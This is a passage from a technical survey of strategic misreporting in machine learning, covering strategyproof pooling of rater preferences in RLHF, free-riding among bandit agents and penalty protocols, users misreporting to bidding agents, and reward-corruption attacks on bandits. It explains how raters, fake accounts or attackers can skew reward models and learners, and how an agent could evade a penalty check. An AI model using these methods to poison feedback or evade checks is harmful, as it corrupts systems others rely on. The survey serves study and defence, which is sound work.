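Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the hyperrectangle by letting raters vote on each question the model will face. They assume the learner already knows the reported weights, so their work does not deal with noisy labels. Each question has two answers, the weights show which one a rater would choose, and a vote decides between them. Exaggeration has no effect because only the direction of a preference counts. A rater's total value is the sum of his values for the individual questions, so he has no reason to give up one vote to influence another.

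The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not prevent this, since each vote has only two candidates. But a chatbot can give countless answers, and whoever picks the two to vote on has a great deal of power. A majority vote also ignores how strongly raters feel, as the median does.

They also give a general test: a method is strategyproof exactly when each person gets his favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on what the others report. In the warmth example, if the other two raters report 1 and 1, the third rater's menu contains only z = 1. If the others report 1 and −1, the menu contains both extremes, and he gets the one he prefers.

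Obeying a randomly chosen rater also gives raters no reason to misreport. With weights of 1, 1 and −5, this rule gives an average welfare of −1/3, better than the median's −1, but with weights of 1, 1 and −1 it gives 1/9, worse than the median's 1/3.

A developer can get the same average effect as a lottery without holding one. If 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to B, the model can give A 60 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can match such a lottery across all questions. Ordinary pooled training can produce such a model if raters always choose the answer they prefer and each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every question.

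This is compatible with the Borda-count result, because the two papers consider different uses of the reward model. The lottery must sometimes give less popular answers. If the developer trains the model to give only the highest-scoring answer, raters again have a reason to underrate a competing answer.

### A smaller price in a simpler problem

The accuracy lost by making honest reporting each person's best choice need not grow with the number of people. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies people who each report one number to a system that fits a formula with d coefficients to all the reports. Each person wants the formula's prediction for them to be close to their true number. The usual method minimises the total squared error, and people can manipulate it by misreporting their numbers.

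With one coefficient, the system predicts the same number for everyone. If the true numbers are 1, 1 and −5, the usual method predicts their average, −1, and the total squared error is 24. Predicting the median, 1, gives an error of 36, or 1.5 times as much. With d coefficients, Huang and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of absolute errors, giving more weight to people whose predictions the formula can change more easily. The squared error is then at most d + 1 times the minimum, however many people report, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller multiple.

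If people care about their absolute error, a random rule can reduce the factor below 2. It selects about half as many people as there are coefficients, matches their reports exactly, and uses the remaining degrees of freedom to fit everyone else. If people care about their squared error, randomness does not improve the guarantee.

Honesty requires less sacrifice here because each person cares about only one prediction, whereas a rater may care about everything a chatbot does. As evidence of how people behave in this setting, Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study in which people misreported more under the usual method than under a strategyproof one. They also describe how managers of Zara clothing shops often inflated their requests for popular items when stock was short, because the company used those requests in its forecasts.

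Another approach is to train the rule for combining reports so that lying rarely benefits the rater. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes neural networks that run auctions and are penalized during training for the most a bidder could gain by lying. That gain is estimated by searching for profitable lies, so if the search misses the best lie, the estimate is too low and the auction appears more resistant to lying than it is.

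### Accounts, coalitions and unstable preferences

The pessimistic median requires each label to be linked to the person who supplied it. If the third rater in the warmth example opens two more accounts, the reported weights become 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, and the median moves to −1. Even if nobody opens extra accounts, most chatbot users rate too few answers for the learner to estimate their weights. The method is better suited to a fixed panel of paid raters whose identities the developer knows.

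Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance. If later comparisons depended on earlier labels, a rater could mislabel early comparisons to influence which ones came next, and their proof does not cover this.

Nor does the guarantee cover groups of raters who coordinate. Suppose three raters have these weights for humour and formality:

| Rater | Humour | Formality |
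|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 5 |
| Third | −9 | −9 |

Both medians are −1, so the learner sets both features to −1. The first two raters get −4 each and the third gets 18. If the first two agree to report that they like both features, the learner sets both to 1. The first two then get 4 each and the third gets −18. Neither could have achieved this alone, and average welfare falls from 3.3 to −3.3. Huang and colleagues' rule resists coalitions, but only in their simpler problem.

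All of these methods also assume that raters have settled preferences to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions this with data from two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, an inconsistent rater has weak preferences. But if he is guessing, or answering a question he has never thought about, he has no true weights to report, so a rule that rewards honesty cannot elicit them.

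## Agents that share results and may skip the exploring

A rater who guesses supplies poor data because he has no settled preference, but agents that pool their results may do so because good data takes effort to collect. Unlike diners on a restaurant site, these agents stay long enough to benefit from exploration. But each would like the others to do the exploring, which economists call free-riding.

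### Why free-riding pays

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, compare an agent that learns alone with a free-rider that watches it. The lone agent's regret grows at least like log t over t rounds, because it must keep checking the options that look worse. The free-rider's regret can stay below a fixed limit however long it plays. If the lone agent uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, the free-rider doesn't need to see the rewards and can pick whichever option the lone agent has chosen most often.

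In the opening example, A satisfies 60 per cent of users and B 50 per cent. A platform that explores will try B now and then, losing 0.1 each time. A rival that copies the platform's most frequent choice will soon use A in every round without those losses. Jung and colleagues note that paid services already help advertisers learn from competitors' campaigns in this way. Copying is harder when agents want different things, because the free-rider may then need to know what the others value and what rewards they got.

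The advantage disappears if everyone free-rides. If two platforms copy each other and both have mostly used B, neither will try A again, and each will permanently lose 0.1 per round. Duan (2025) also warns in *Human-in-the-loop Learning Through Decentralized Communication Mechanisms* that widespread free-riding leaves a system without the exploration it needs to find the best options.

### Making exploration predictable

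Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior*, try to prevent this with a penalty. In their model, M agents face the same bandit problem for T rounds. All have the same options in each round, and d numbers x describe each option. Its reward is

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_dx_d + noise,

where the θs are unknown weights, the same for everyone, and the noise has a variance of 1. From time to time a coordinator asks each agent for its estimate of the weights, sends back pooled statistics from the others, and charges a penalty. It never sees what an agent chose or what reward it got. Each agent wants the lowest total of regret and penalties. "Incentive-compatible" here covers both exploring as instructed and reporting the estimate honestly.

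The agents' instructions are called LSHON, the Low-Switching Honest protocol.

1. After each exchange with the coordinator, the agent works out a range of plausible weights from its own data and the pooled data.
2. In each round, it chooses the option with the highest reward under any weights in that range. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule for linear problems.
3. It keeps the same range until the next exchange, whatever results it gets.
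4. At the next exchange, it reports its best estimate of the weights, using all the data it now has.

The third step delays learning, but it lets the coordinator check the agent's work. The range depends only on information the coordinator already has, so the coordinator can calculate which options an honest agent must have chosen. It can then recover a summary of the rewards from the reported estimate, much as multiplying an average by the number of results gives their total. The coordinator calls an exchange only when the pooled information has grown by a set factor, so exchanges are infrequent, at most of order d·log T.

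Honest agents also all choose the same option as each other in every round, so they share the regret from exploring equally. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) shows why an unequal split can fail. Suppose a rule assigns most of the exploring to one agent at random, which gives that agent twice the regret it would have alone. That agent leaves, the rule assigns the exploring to another, and the group eventually breaks up.

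### The penalty formula

The coordinator follows MONPEN, the Monetary Penalty protocol. It compares an agent's reported estimate with a second estimate based on the other agents' results since the last exchange, which this agent has not seen. Both are estimates of the same weights, so if everyone is honest, the difference between them averages zero and has a known variance. The coordinator rescales the difference so that each of its d components, z, should have a variance of 1. With x = z², the penalty for each component is

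P(x) = [√(2πx) / (1 + x)^(1+c)]·e^(x/2) − 1/c,

where c is a small positive constant. The agent pays the average over the d components.

For an honest agent, z has a standard normal distribution, so x has density e^(−x/2)/√(2πx). Multiplying this by the first part of the formula cancels the exponentials and the square roots. The expected penalty is therefore

∫₀^∞ (1 + x)^(−1−c) dx − 1/c = 1/c − 1/c = 0.

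A free-rider has less data, so its estimate is less precise and some component of z has a variance σ² above 1. The exponentials no longer cancel, and the integral becomes

(1/σ)·∫₀^∞ (1 + x)^(−1−c)·e^((x/2)(1 − 1/σ²)) dx.

The exponential now grows with x, so the expected penalty is infinite. The penalty is also infinite in expectation if an agent explores properly but adds a constant to its estimate, because z then no longer averages zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that everyone following LSHON is a Nash equilibrium.

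In that equilibrium, each agent's regret is of order d·√(T/M), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with d·√T for an agent working alone. With 16 agents, each has a quarter of the regret it would have alone, which is 2,500 instead of 10,000 if d is 10 and T is a million, ignoring constants. No form of cooperation can achieve a better order, because 16 agents who immediately shared everything would have no more information than one agent with 16 million rounds. That agent's regret would be 40,000, or 2,500 each when divided among the 16.

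### A deterrent made of rare disasters

The infinite penalty comes from values of z that almost never occur. Suppose 16 agents are estimating a single weight and c is 0.1, as in one of the paper's experiments. If one agent does only half its exploring before the first exchange, the variance of z rises from 1 to 1.94, and the chance that z is more than 3 away from zero rises from 0.3 per cent to 3 per cent.

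The test becomes much weaker later because an agent's estimate also uses the pooled data. Suppose each agent has 1,000 results at one exchange and should collect another 1,000 before the next. An agent that collects none can still base its estimate on 16,000 results, compared with 17,000 if it had collected its share. The variance of z is then only 1.03, so the chance of a value beyond 3 stays at about 0.3 per cent.

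An honest agent would see a value beyond 5 about once in 1.7 million tests. If we ignore those rare cases, free-riding raises the expected penalty by about 43 at the first exchange but by only 0.2 at the later one. The agent could well save more than 0.2 by skipping 1,000 rounds of exploration.

The formula also exposes honest agents to rare, enormous charges, about 93,000 when z is 5 and 19 million when z is 6, in a problem where the best option earns at most 1 a round on average. The median charge is −8.6, meaning that the coordinator pays the agent, and the rare large charges bring the average to zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues assume that a contract makes the penalties enforceable, and acknowledge that an agent could end up worse off than if it had stayed out. If bankruptcy or the law limits what the coordinator can collect, the expected penalty for free-riding is finite and their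 proof no longer holds.

### Tests with film ratings

For their main experiment, the team built a recommendation problem from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Over 4,096 rounds, ten agents chose among 1,682 films, each described by 100 numbers. The team averaged the results over three runs. One agent never explored and always chose the film that looked best on the latest estimate, but it reported its estimates honestly.

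The free-rider had lower regret than the other nine agents, but its penalties outweighed the gain. The paper shows the amounts only in plots. The penalties differed mostly in the first few exchanges. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that after that, the honest agents were also mostly choosing the film that looked best. The growing share of pooled data in everyone's estimate may also have made the later penalties similar.

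The honest agents also paid, and the team suggests dividing the penalties equally among all agents afterwards. It is surprising that honest agents had to pay, because the printed formula would usually pay them, and the paper does not explain the difference. The simulated noise was also well below the level the formula assumes, so this experiment does not test the theorem under its own conditions.

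In a second, fully simulated test with 25 agents, the free-rider followed LSHON in some rounds and did nothing in the rest. It received heavy penalties when it took part in up to 75 per cent of rounds, but at 90 per cent or more, the penalties no longer reliably distinguished it from an honest agent.

The team also tested rewards that were noisier than the formula assumes. Honest agents' penalties stayed small at a noise level of 1.2 but were large at 1.5 and 2. In theory, any underestimate of the noise makes an honest agent's expected penalty infinite, because the coordinator mistakes the extra noise for missing data. The penalties at 1.2 were probably small because the simulation was too short to include the extreme values.

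### Lies the penalty misses

MONPEN compares the agents with one another because the coordinator doesn't know the true weights. If every agent adds the same amount to the same weight, the differences between them don't change and no agent incurs a penalty. If the others share a bias and one agent stays honest, that agent differs from the rest and its expected penalty is infinite. So honesty is the best choice only if the others are honest too.

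Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of a single exchange, nobody free-rides and everyone adds the same bias, which may be zero. They note that a shared bias worsens regret, since the agents mislead the coordinator together. Agents in their model have no reason to want such a bias, but streaming services that all wanted to promote the same studio's films could do so without penalty.

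The proof also leaves a gap when there are only two agents. Each is tested only against the other, so if one explores more than it should, the other can explore less and both can still pass.

A further assumption is that an agent can lie only by adding a constant to its estimate, and that this constant does not depend on its data. Without this limit, an agent can gain by lying. For example, multiplying its honest estimate by 0.99 adds a tiny bias but also makes the estimate slightly less variable, so the extreme values that lead to enormous charges become rarer. At the first exchange among 16 agents, with 100 results each, a true weight of 0.5 and c = 0.1, this lowers the agent's expected penalty from zero to about −6.6, which means that on average the coordinator pays the agent to misreport.

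Agents must also know nothing about the weights beforehand. A company with data from another source could report a precise estimate without exploring. And the model leaves out competition, although companies in the same market may not want their rivals to learn faster.

### Paying agents to share

Other researchers reward agents for sharing instead of penalising them for not exploring. Much of this work concerns federated bandits, in which agents keep their raw data and send summaries to a server. *Pay to Learn, Share to Earn* (2026) observes that agents free-ride because contributing results takes effort and using the pooled results takes little. *Incentivized Communication for Federated Bandits* (2023) introduced payments for sharing data but left truthful reporting to later work.

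Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits*, point out that the 2023 scheme pays agents whatever they say sharing costs them, so agents gain by exaggerating. Their server instead looks for a low-cost group of agents whose data contain enough of the total information. It pays each member the highest cost that member could have claimed and still been chosen. If the server needs one of two equally informative agents, whose costs are 3 and 5, it chooses the first and pays 5. As with the advertisers' bids, an agent's claim affects whether the server chooses it but not how much it receives.

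Regret is of the same order as when everyone shares for free, but the server overpays, by 2 in this example. An irreplaceable agent could demand an unlimited amount, although Wei and colleagues show that suitable settings avoid this. "Truthful" here refers only to agents' reports of their cost of sharing. The server does not check the data, so an agent could invent results and still be paid.

Duan notes that payments are hard to introduce on platforms such as Tripadvisor and Waze. Barnea and colleagues avoid money by using access to shared data as the incentive. In their mechanism, CAOS, the agents first show one another which option they chose. Only those who followed the agreed rule then exchange the rewards they observed, and each passes on everything it receives so that all have the same information. If an agent skips its share of the exploring, the others permanently stop sharing with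 it. An agent may also leave when it expects to gain nothing more from the group.

Barnea and colleagues prove that following CAOS is a Nash equilibrium. When m agents use an upper-confidence-bound rule, the part of each agent's regret that grows with time is about 1/m of what it would be if the agent worked alone. Worse equilibria also exist, including one where nobody shares and one where a single agent explores and publishes its results while the rest free-ride.

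CAOS requires the environment to certify every choice and reward, for example with a digital signature, so that agents can withhold results but cannot fake them. Barnea and colleagues suggest that AI agents writing code or doing research for different users could share what they learn this way. They leave open what happens when agents can misreport their results.

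## Users who misreport to their own learning agent

A user who delegates a task to an AI agent has to tell it what he wants. An advertiser, for instance, tells his bidding software what a click is worth to him, and the software then enters thousands of auctions on his behalf. In the truthful auctions discussed earlier, the platform did the learning, but here each advertiser's software learns how to bid. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that an advertiser can benefit from lying to his software about this value, even when the software works only for him and the lie makes it pursue the wrong goal.

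### Reports as moves in a game

In their model, each user has one agent.

1. Each user gives his agent a report, such as his production cost or the value of a click.
2. The agents play the same game for T rounds. In each round every agent picks an action and then sees what the others did.
3. Each agent works out its rewards from its user's report, and learns to keep its regret low.
4. A user's payoff is what the outcomes are worth to him on average, given his true preferences.

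Users decide only what to report, so their reports are moves in a second game, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game. The meta-game is "manipulation-free" if honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, which is what "incentive-compatible" means in this setting.

When every agent has low regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would have done better by always playing the same action. Many games have several such equilibria, and some low-regret algorithms then never settle on one. Kolumbus and Nisan therefore analyse three classes of games in which the average play can converge to only one equilibrium.

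### Two firms that understate their costs

One class is Cournot competition, in which two firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In their example the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, where the qs are the firms' outputs, and each unit costs either firm ½. If the firms report costs of x₁ and x₂ and both produce something, firm 1's agent settles on an average output of

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁) / 3,

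and firm 2's output follows the same formula with the xs swapped. If firm 2 is honest, firm 1's true profit is x₁(3/2 − 2x₁)/9, which is highest when it reports 3/8.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

Firm 1 understates its cost, which makes its own agent produce too much. The price drops, and firm 2's agent learns to produce less. Firm 1 gains more from firm 2's lower output than it loses by overproducing. But firm 2 has the same incentive, so both firms understate their costs in the equilibrium of the meta-game, shown in the last row. Both earn less there than if both had been honest, while buyers pay a lower price.

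A firm with much lower costs than its rival can profit from misreporting them, even in equilibrium. If its cost is 0.2 and its rival's is 0.55, it reports 0.1, the rival stops producing, and its profit rises from 0.147 with honest reports to 0.158. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honesty is an equilibrium only if both costs are zero or at least one firm would produce nothing anyway.

In the second class, dominance-solvable games, players can repeatedly discard actions that are always worse than another until a single outcome remains. Suppose a seller earns 3 from poor work and 2 from good work if the customer buys, and 1 and 0 respectively if the customer stays away. The customer gets 2 from buying good work, 0 from buying poor work, and 1 from staying away. Poor work always pays the seller more, so an honest seller's agent delivers it, the customer's agent learns to stay away, and each side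 gets 1. If the seller instead tells his agent that poor work is worthless to him, the agent always delivers good work, the customer's agent learns to buy, and both sides benefit from the lie, getting 2 each.

The third class covers games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In one example, a player who misreports alone raises his average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3. In equilibrium, though, both players misreport, and each gets the same payoff as if both had been honest.

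### Why low regret is not enough

An agent's regret over T rounds is

R = max over a of Σ u(a, oₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, oₜ),

where u is its reward, aₜ is its action in round t and oₜ is what the other agents did. The formula compares the agent's results with those of the best single action a, but keeps the others' actions as they were. Those agents are learning too, so with a different report they would have acted differently.

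In the Cournot example, firm 1 has no regret if it reports honestly, because it produces 1/6, which is the best reply to its rival's 1/6. If firm 1 reports 3/8 instead, its rival produces only 1/8. Given firm 1's true cost, the best reply would be 3/16, for a profit of 0.035, but its agent produces 1/4 and earns 0.031. Misreporting raises firm 1's true regret from zero to about 0.004 a round, but also raises its profit from 0.028 to 0.031. If nothing in the environment responded to the agent, an honest report would be best in the long run, because low regret would then mean earning almost as much as possible.

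Reporting 3/8 gives firm 1 what it would get if it committed to an output of 1/4 and its rival chose its most profitable output in response. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that an opponent can lead any low-regret learner to this outcome by repeating the same strategy every round.

An opponent can do even better against some learners. Hartline gives a game in which the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is roughly how Hedge behaves. For 500 rounds the opponent plays a move that makes Left earn 0.1, Middle −1 and Right 0, so the learner picks Left. For the next 500 rounds the opponent plays a move that makes Left earn −1, Middle 1 and Right 0. Left loses its lead after 50 of these rounds, but Middle is still far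 behind because of its early losses, so the learner picks Right for the remaining 450.

The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds, or 900 in total. If the learner had replied as well as possible, no fixed strategy could have earned the opponent more than zero. The learner still has zero regret, because it earned nothing overall and no single action would have earned it more.

The mistake does count toward swap regret, the stricter measure used in the work on users who don't know their place in the queue, because Middle would have earned 450 more in the rounds when the learner picked Right. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds that any learner without low swap regret can be exploited this way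 in some game. But firm 1 lies only to reach the Stackelberg outcome, so its lie would work just as well if firm 2's agent had low swap regret.

### Second-price and first-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves do best by bidding their true values. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan study two users whose agents bid repeatedly for the same kind of item. The agents use multiplicative weights, the family of methods that includes Hedge.

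Suppose the users report values of 1 and 0.5. The first user's agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and then wins every auction. The second user's agent now earns nothing no matter what it bids, so it gets no feedback that would push its bids up to 0.5. Its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, and the winner pays only about 0.27 on average.

This gives a user with a lower value a reason to exaggerate. If his true value is 0.4 and his rival's is 0.5, he always loses when he reports honestly, but when he reports 1 he always wins and gains about 0.13 each time. A still higher report does slightly better, because the rival's agent then gets fewer early wins from which to learn that high bids are profitable. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the effect on prices to be smaller in real markets, which have many advertisers with varying values.

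The cause is a lack of exploration. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier result by Feng and colleagues. If all agents first bid at random for long enough, each learns that bidding its reported value is best, and the second-price auction reaches its truthful equilibrium. The user whose value is 0.4 would then have to pay 0.5 to win, so he would gain nothing by exaggerating.

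In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so people who bid for themselves do best to bid less than their values. Learning agents learn to do this on their own. The agent with the higher reported value ends up bidding just enough to beat the other, so it pays about the lower reported value. This means the users are in effect in a second-price auction, and reporting honestly is best for each of them, apart from a loss that vanishes over time. The user whose value is 0.4 but who reports 1 would win at a price of about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time.

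This matters in practice because Google's ad exchange switched from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019. But Kolumbus and Nisan's proof assumes that the agents' average play converges. Deng and colleagues prove that play may never converge to an equilibrium when one bidder values the item more than everyone else, which is the usual case. Their counterexample uses an algorithm that doesn't guarantee low regret, and Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that their result holds for multiplicative weights without assuming convergence.

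Users also have an incentive to misreport in a first-price auction for two advertising slots, where one slot gets twice as many clicks as the other. For two users who both value a click at 1, Kolumbus and Nisan predict that one will report as high a value as possible and the other about 0.54. The auctioneer's share of the total value then falls from 31 per cent to 11 per cent. The prediction rests on formulas that match their simulations but that they have not proved.

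### Reporting a budget

Advertisers often give their bidding software a budget instead of a value per click. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) proves that an advertiser can then gain by misreporting in both first-price and second-price auctions. In its second-price example, two advertisers compete to appear beside four searches. If the first advertiser reports her true budget of 20, she may win two searches, worth about 42 to her. If she reports a budget of 10, she wins three, worth about 72.

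Both outcomes are equilibria between the two bidding programs, so the honest report can also lead to the better one. The lie helps her by ruling out the worse one. With a budget of only 10, her program would have to bid so little in the worse outcome that her rival could also afford one of her two searches. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) calls the 2023 definition stringent because it requires honesty to do at least as well in every equilibrium, and proposes judging a format by how advertisers would rank the possible reports overall.

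Alimohammadi and colleagues find one exception. A first-price auction rewards honest reports if each program must bid the same fraction of its advertiser's value on every search. Bidding a fixed fraction is a poor strategy in such an auction, and advertisers might get around the requirement by splitting a campaign into several with different budgets.

### The gain from misreporting to a fixed proxy

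Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, gives a general formula for the gain from lying. It concerns a proxy, an agent that turns each report into an action by a fixed rule. Let π(t) be the proxy's action when the user reports t, let s be the truth, and let U(m) be the user's expected payoff from action m when the other proxies stay the same. The most he can gain by misreporting is

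max over t of U(π(t)) − U(π(s)).

By choosing a report, the user in effect chooses among the actions that some report would lead the agent to take. The most the user can gain by misreporting is therefore the best payoff from any of those actions minus the payoff from the action that an honest report produces. Dube calls this difference within-range regret, and honest reporting is best for the user exactly when it is zero.

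For example, suppose a proxy in a first-price auction simply bids whatever value the user reports. The item is worth 0.8 to him, and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a bid of b wins with probability b. His expected payoff is

(0.8 − b) × b.

If he reports honestly, he earns 0, because he pays 0.8 whenever he wins. Reporting 0.4 earns him 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the most any bid can earn, so the within-range regret is 0.16.

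The user's gain from lying depends on which reports the proxy accepts, as well as on how the proxy bids. If it accepted only values of 0.6 or more, the best lie would be 0.6, and the gain would fall to 0.12. If the proxy always bid 0.1, honesty would be optimal because the user's report would have no effect, but he would earn 0.07, which is 0.09 less than the best bid would earn him.

### Why the auction formats change places

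If the proxy bids the reported value, honest reporting is the user's best strategy in a second-price auction. A user who reports b has an expected payoff of 0.8b − b²/2, which is 0.32 for an honest report of 0.8 and 0.24 for a report of 0.4. This is the reverse of Kolumbus and Nisan's result, in which the first-price auction rewards honesty and the second-price auction does not.

In the first-price auction, Dube's proxy never bids less than the reported value, so the user has to understate that value to avoid overpaying. But a learning agent finds the lower bid by itself, so understating the value would only make it give up auctions worth winning.

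Dube's second-price auction example fixes the distribution of rival bids, so a false report can only change which auctions the user wins. When the rival also uses a learning agent, an exaggerated report also stops that agent from learning to bid the rival's full value, which lowers the price the user pays.

Dube's formula can also cover this case if we treat the whole series of auctions as one action. The user whose value is 0.4 earns 0 by reporting honestly and about 0.13 per auction by reporting 1, so his within-range regret is at least 0.13. When he reports honestly, his agent's ordinary regret in the same auctions is close to zero, because ordinary regret holds the rival's high bids fixed.

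### Reported preferences and reported rewards

The users in these models report preferences, such as a cost or a value, before play begins. Their agents then observe the other agents' actions or the auction results. Diners on a review site instead report rewards, which the site cannot observe directly.

A user can also gain by lying about rewards, if the lies are consistent. Suppose firm 1 tells its agent its profit after every round, but calculates that profit as if each unit cost 3/8. The agent gets the same numbers as if the firm had reported that cost at the start, so it learns to overproduce in the same way.

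The favourable result for first-price auctions does not carry over easily to users who report after every round. Such a user can start reporting differently partway through, much as the opponent in Hartline's game changed its move. Dube notes that a richer language for reports changes which actions a user can bring about. A user who cannot gain from one false value at the start might still gain from a sequence of false rewards.

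Behaviour can also serve as a report. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people who steer a recommendation algorithm through what they engage with. Those who look far enough ahead can steer it towards the items they prefer, but how easily depends on what other users do.

Kolumbus and Nisan's results do not cover a learner that many users share, because each agent in their model serves only one user.

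## Reporters who lie whatever the incentives

The users in Kolumbus and Nisan's model lie only when they gain from it, so a different auction can make them honest. Some people will lie under any rule, so a platform also needs a learning method that limits the damage they do. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes bots that run searches to bring up a certain advertisement and then never click on it. The platform concludes that the advertisement is unpopular and shows a competitor's instead.

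### How few false reports it takes

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves that an attacker can control almost all of a standard learner's choices with very little manipulation. In each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the reward it produced, and can change that reward by any amount before the learner records it. The attacker does not know the arms' true average rewards. The theorem assumes that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with a known spread σ.

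The attacker picks a target, which can be any arm except the best. Against an upper-confidence-bound rule with K arms, he can with high probability make the learner choose the target in at least

T − (K − 1)·[2 + 9(σ/D)²·log T]

of the T rounds, where D is a margin he sets. The total amount by which he changes the rewards also grows only about as fast as log T. With two arms and D equal to σ, the learner chooses the target in all but about 126 of a million rounds. Jun and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the epsilon-greedy rule, which usually picks the arm with the highest average but sometimes picks one at random.

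The attack needs few false ratings because the learner soon stops choosing an arm that looks bad. In the opening example, A satisfies 60 per cent of users and B 50 per cent. Suppose an upper-confidence-bound learner runs for 10,000 rounds and the results match the true rates. If everyone is honest, its regret is about 88. If an attacker turns every thumbs-up for A into a thumbs-down, the learner tries A only about 62 times and its regret is about 994. This attack takes 37 false ratings, and would take about 65 over a million rounds.

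This attacker has more power than an ordinary user, because he can change every rating that A receives. Jun and colleagues consider large systems in which separate components choose the arm, collect the reward and update the learner, so someone could alter the data as it passes between them. A diner controls only his own review, so to do the same damage he would need many accounts, or the luck to be among the first to rate A.

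*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) suggests that upper-confidence-bound rules may be the easiest to exploit, since other rules choose partly at random. But random choice alone does not prevent manipulation. EXP3, the low-regret rule that colluding developers could exploit, also chooses at random, and *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can steer algorithms of this kind too. The regret guarantees of these algorithms cover only the rewards they receive, even if those rewards are misreported.

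### Learning at several speeds

Lykouris and colleagues look for a learner whose losses grow gradually with the amount of false feedback. They measure that amount by the corruption budget

C = the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward.

In this model, the attacker must fix his lies for all the arms before the learner draws one. He knows how likely the learner is to draw each arm, but not which one it will draw. The largest change he makes counts even if the learner draws another arm.

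"Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions" starts from a rule that tries the arms in turn and drops one when its average reward falls clearly below another's. If lies change the reported rewards by a total of C, they can move an arm's average over n tries by at most C/n. A learner that knows C can therefore add C/n to each arm's margin of error to avoid dropping the best arm by mistake. But it then explores longer even if nobody lies, and a platform rarely knows C. The paper's algorithm, the Multi-layer Active Arm Elimination Race, avoids both problems.

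1. The learner runs about log₂ T copies of the elimination rule, called layers. Each has its own averages and its own list of surviving arms.
2. In each round, it picks layer number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Any probability left over goes to layer 1.
3. The chosen layer tries whichever of its surviving arms it has tried least, and only that layer records the reward.
4. When a layer drops an arm, all the faster layers drop it too.
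5. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the learner uses an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

Layer 1 gets about half the rounds, so it learns quickly but also receives about half the lies. If C is 200, layer 8 gets one round in 256, and on average the lies change its rewards by less than 1 in total. Suppose the lies have made the fast layers drop A. Layer 8 will eventually drop B because its rewards are worse, which also removes B from the fast layers. Those layers then have no arms left, and the learner goes back to A.

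Write Δ(a) for the gap between arm a's average and the best, and L for log(KT/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order

the sum over all worse arms of (K·C·L + log T)·L / Δ(a).

C is divided by the gap Δ because the learner may use the wrong arm until a slow layer corrects it. Ignoring logarithms, that layer needs about 1/Δ² rounds of its own, which takes about C/Δ² rounds overall. Each of those rounds loses Δ, so the total loss is about C/Δ. The correction can take a long time, since in 10,000 rounds layer 8 would get only about 39, far too few to tell 60 per cent from 50.

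### Making the cost additive

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduce the regret to order

K·C + the sum over all worse arms of [log T / Δ(a)]·log(K·log T / δ).

Lies now add to the regret instead of multiplying it. The algorithm, BARBAR, works in periods of increasing length and never drops an arm for good. It divides each period's tries among the arms according to how much worse each seemed than the best arm in the previous period. An arm that looked 0.1 worse gets four times as many tries as one that looked 0.2 worse. At the end of each period, it estimates the gaps again using only that period's rewards.

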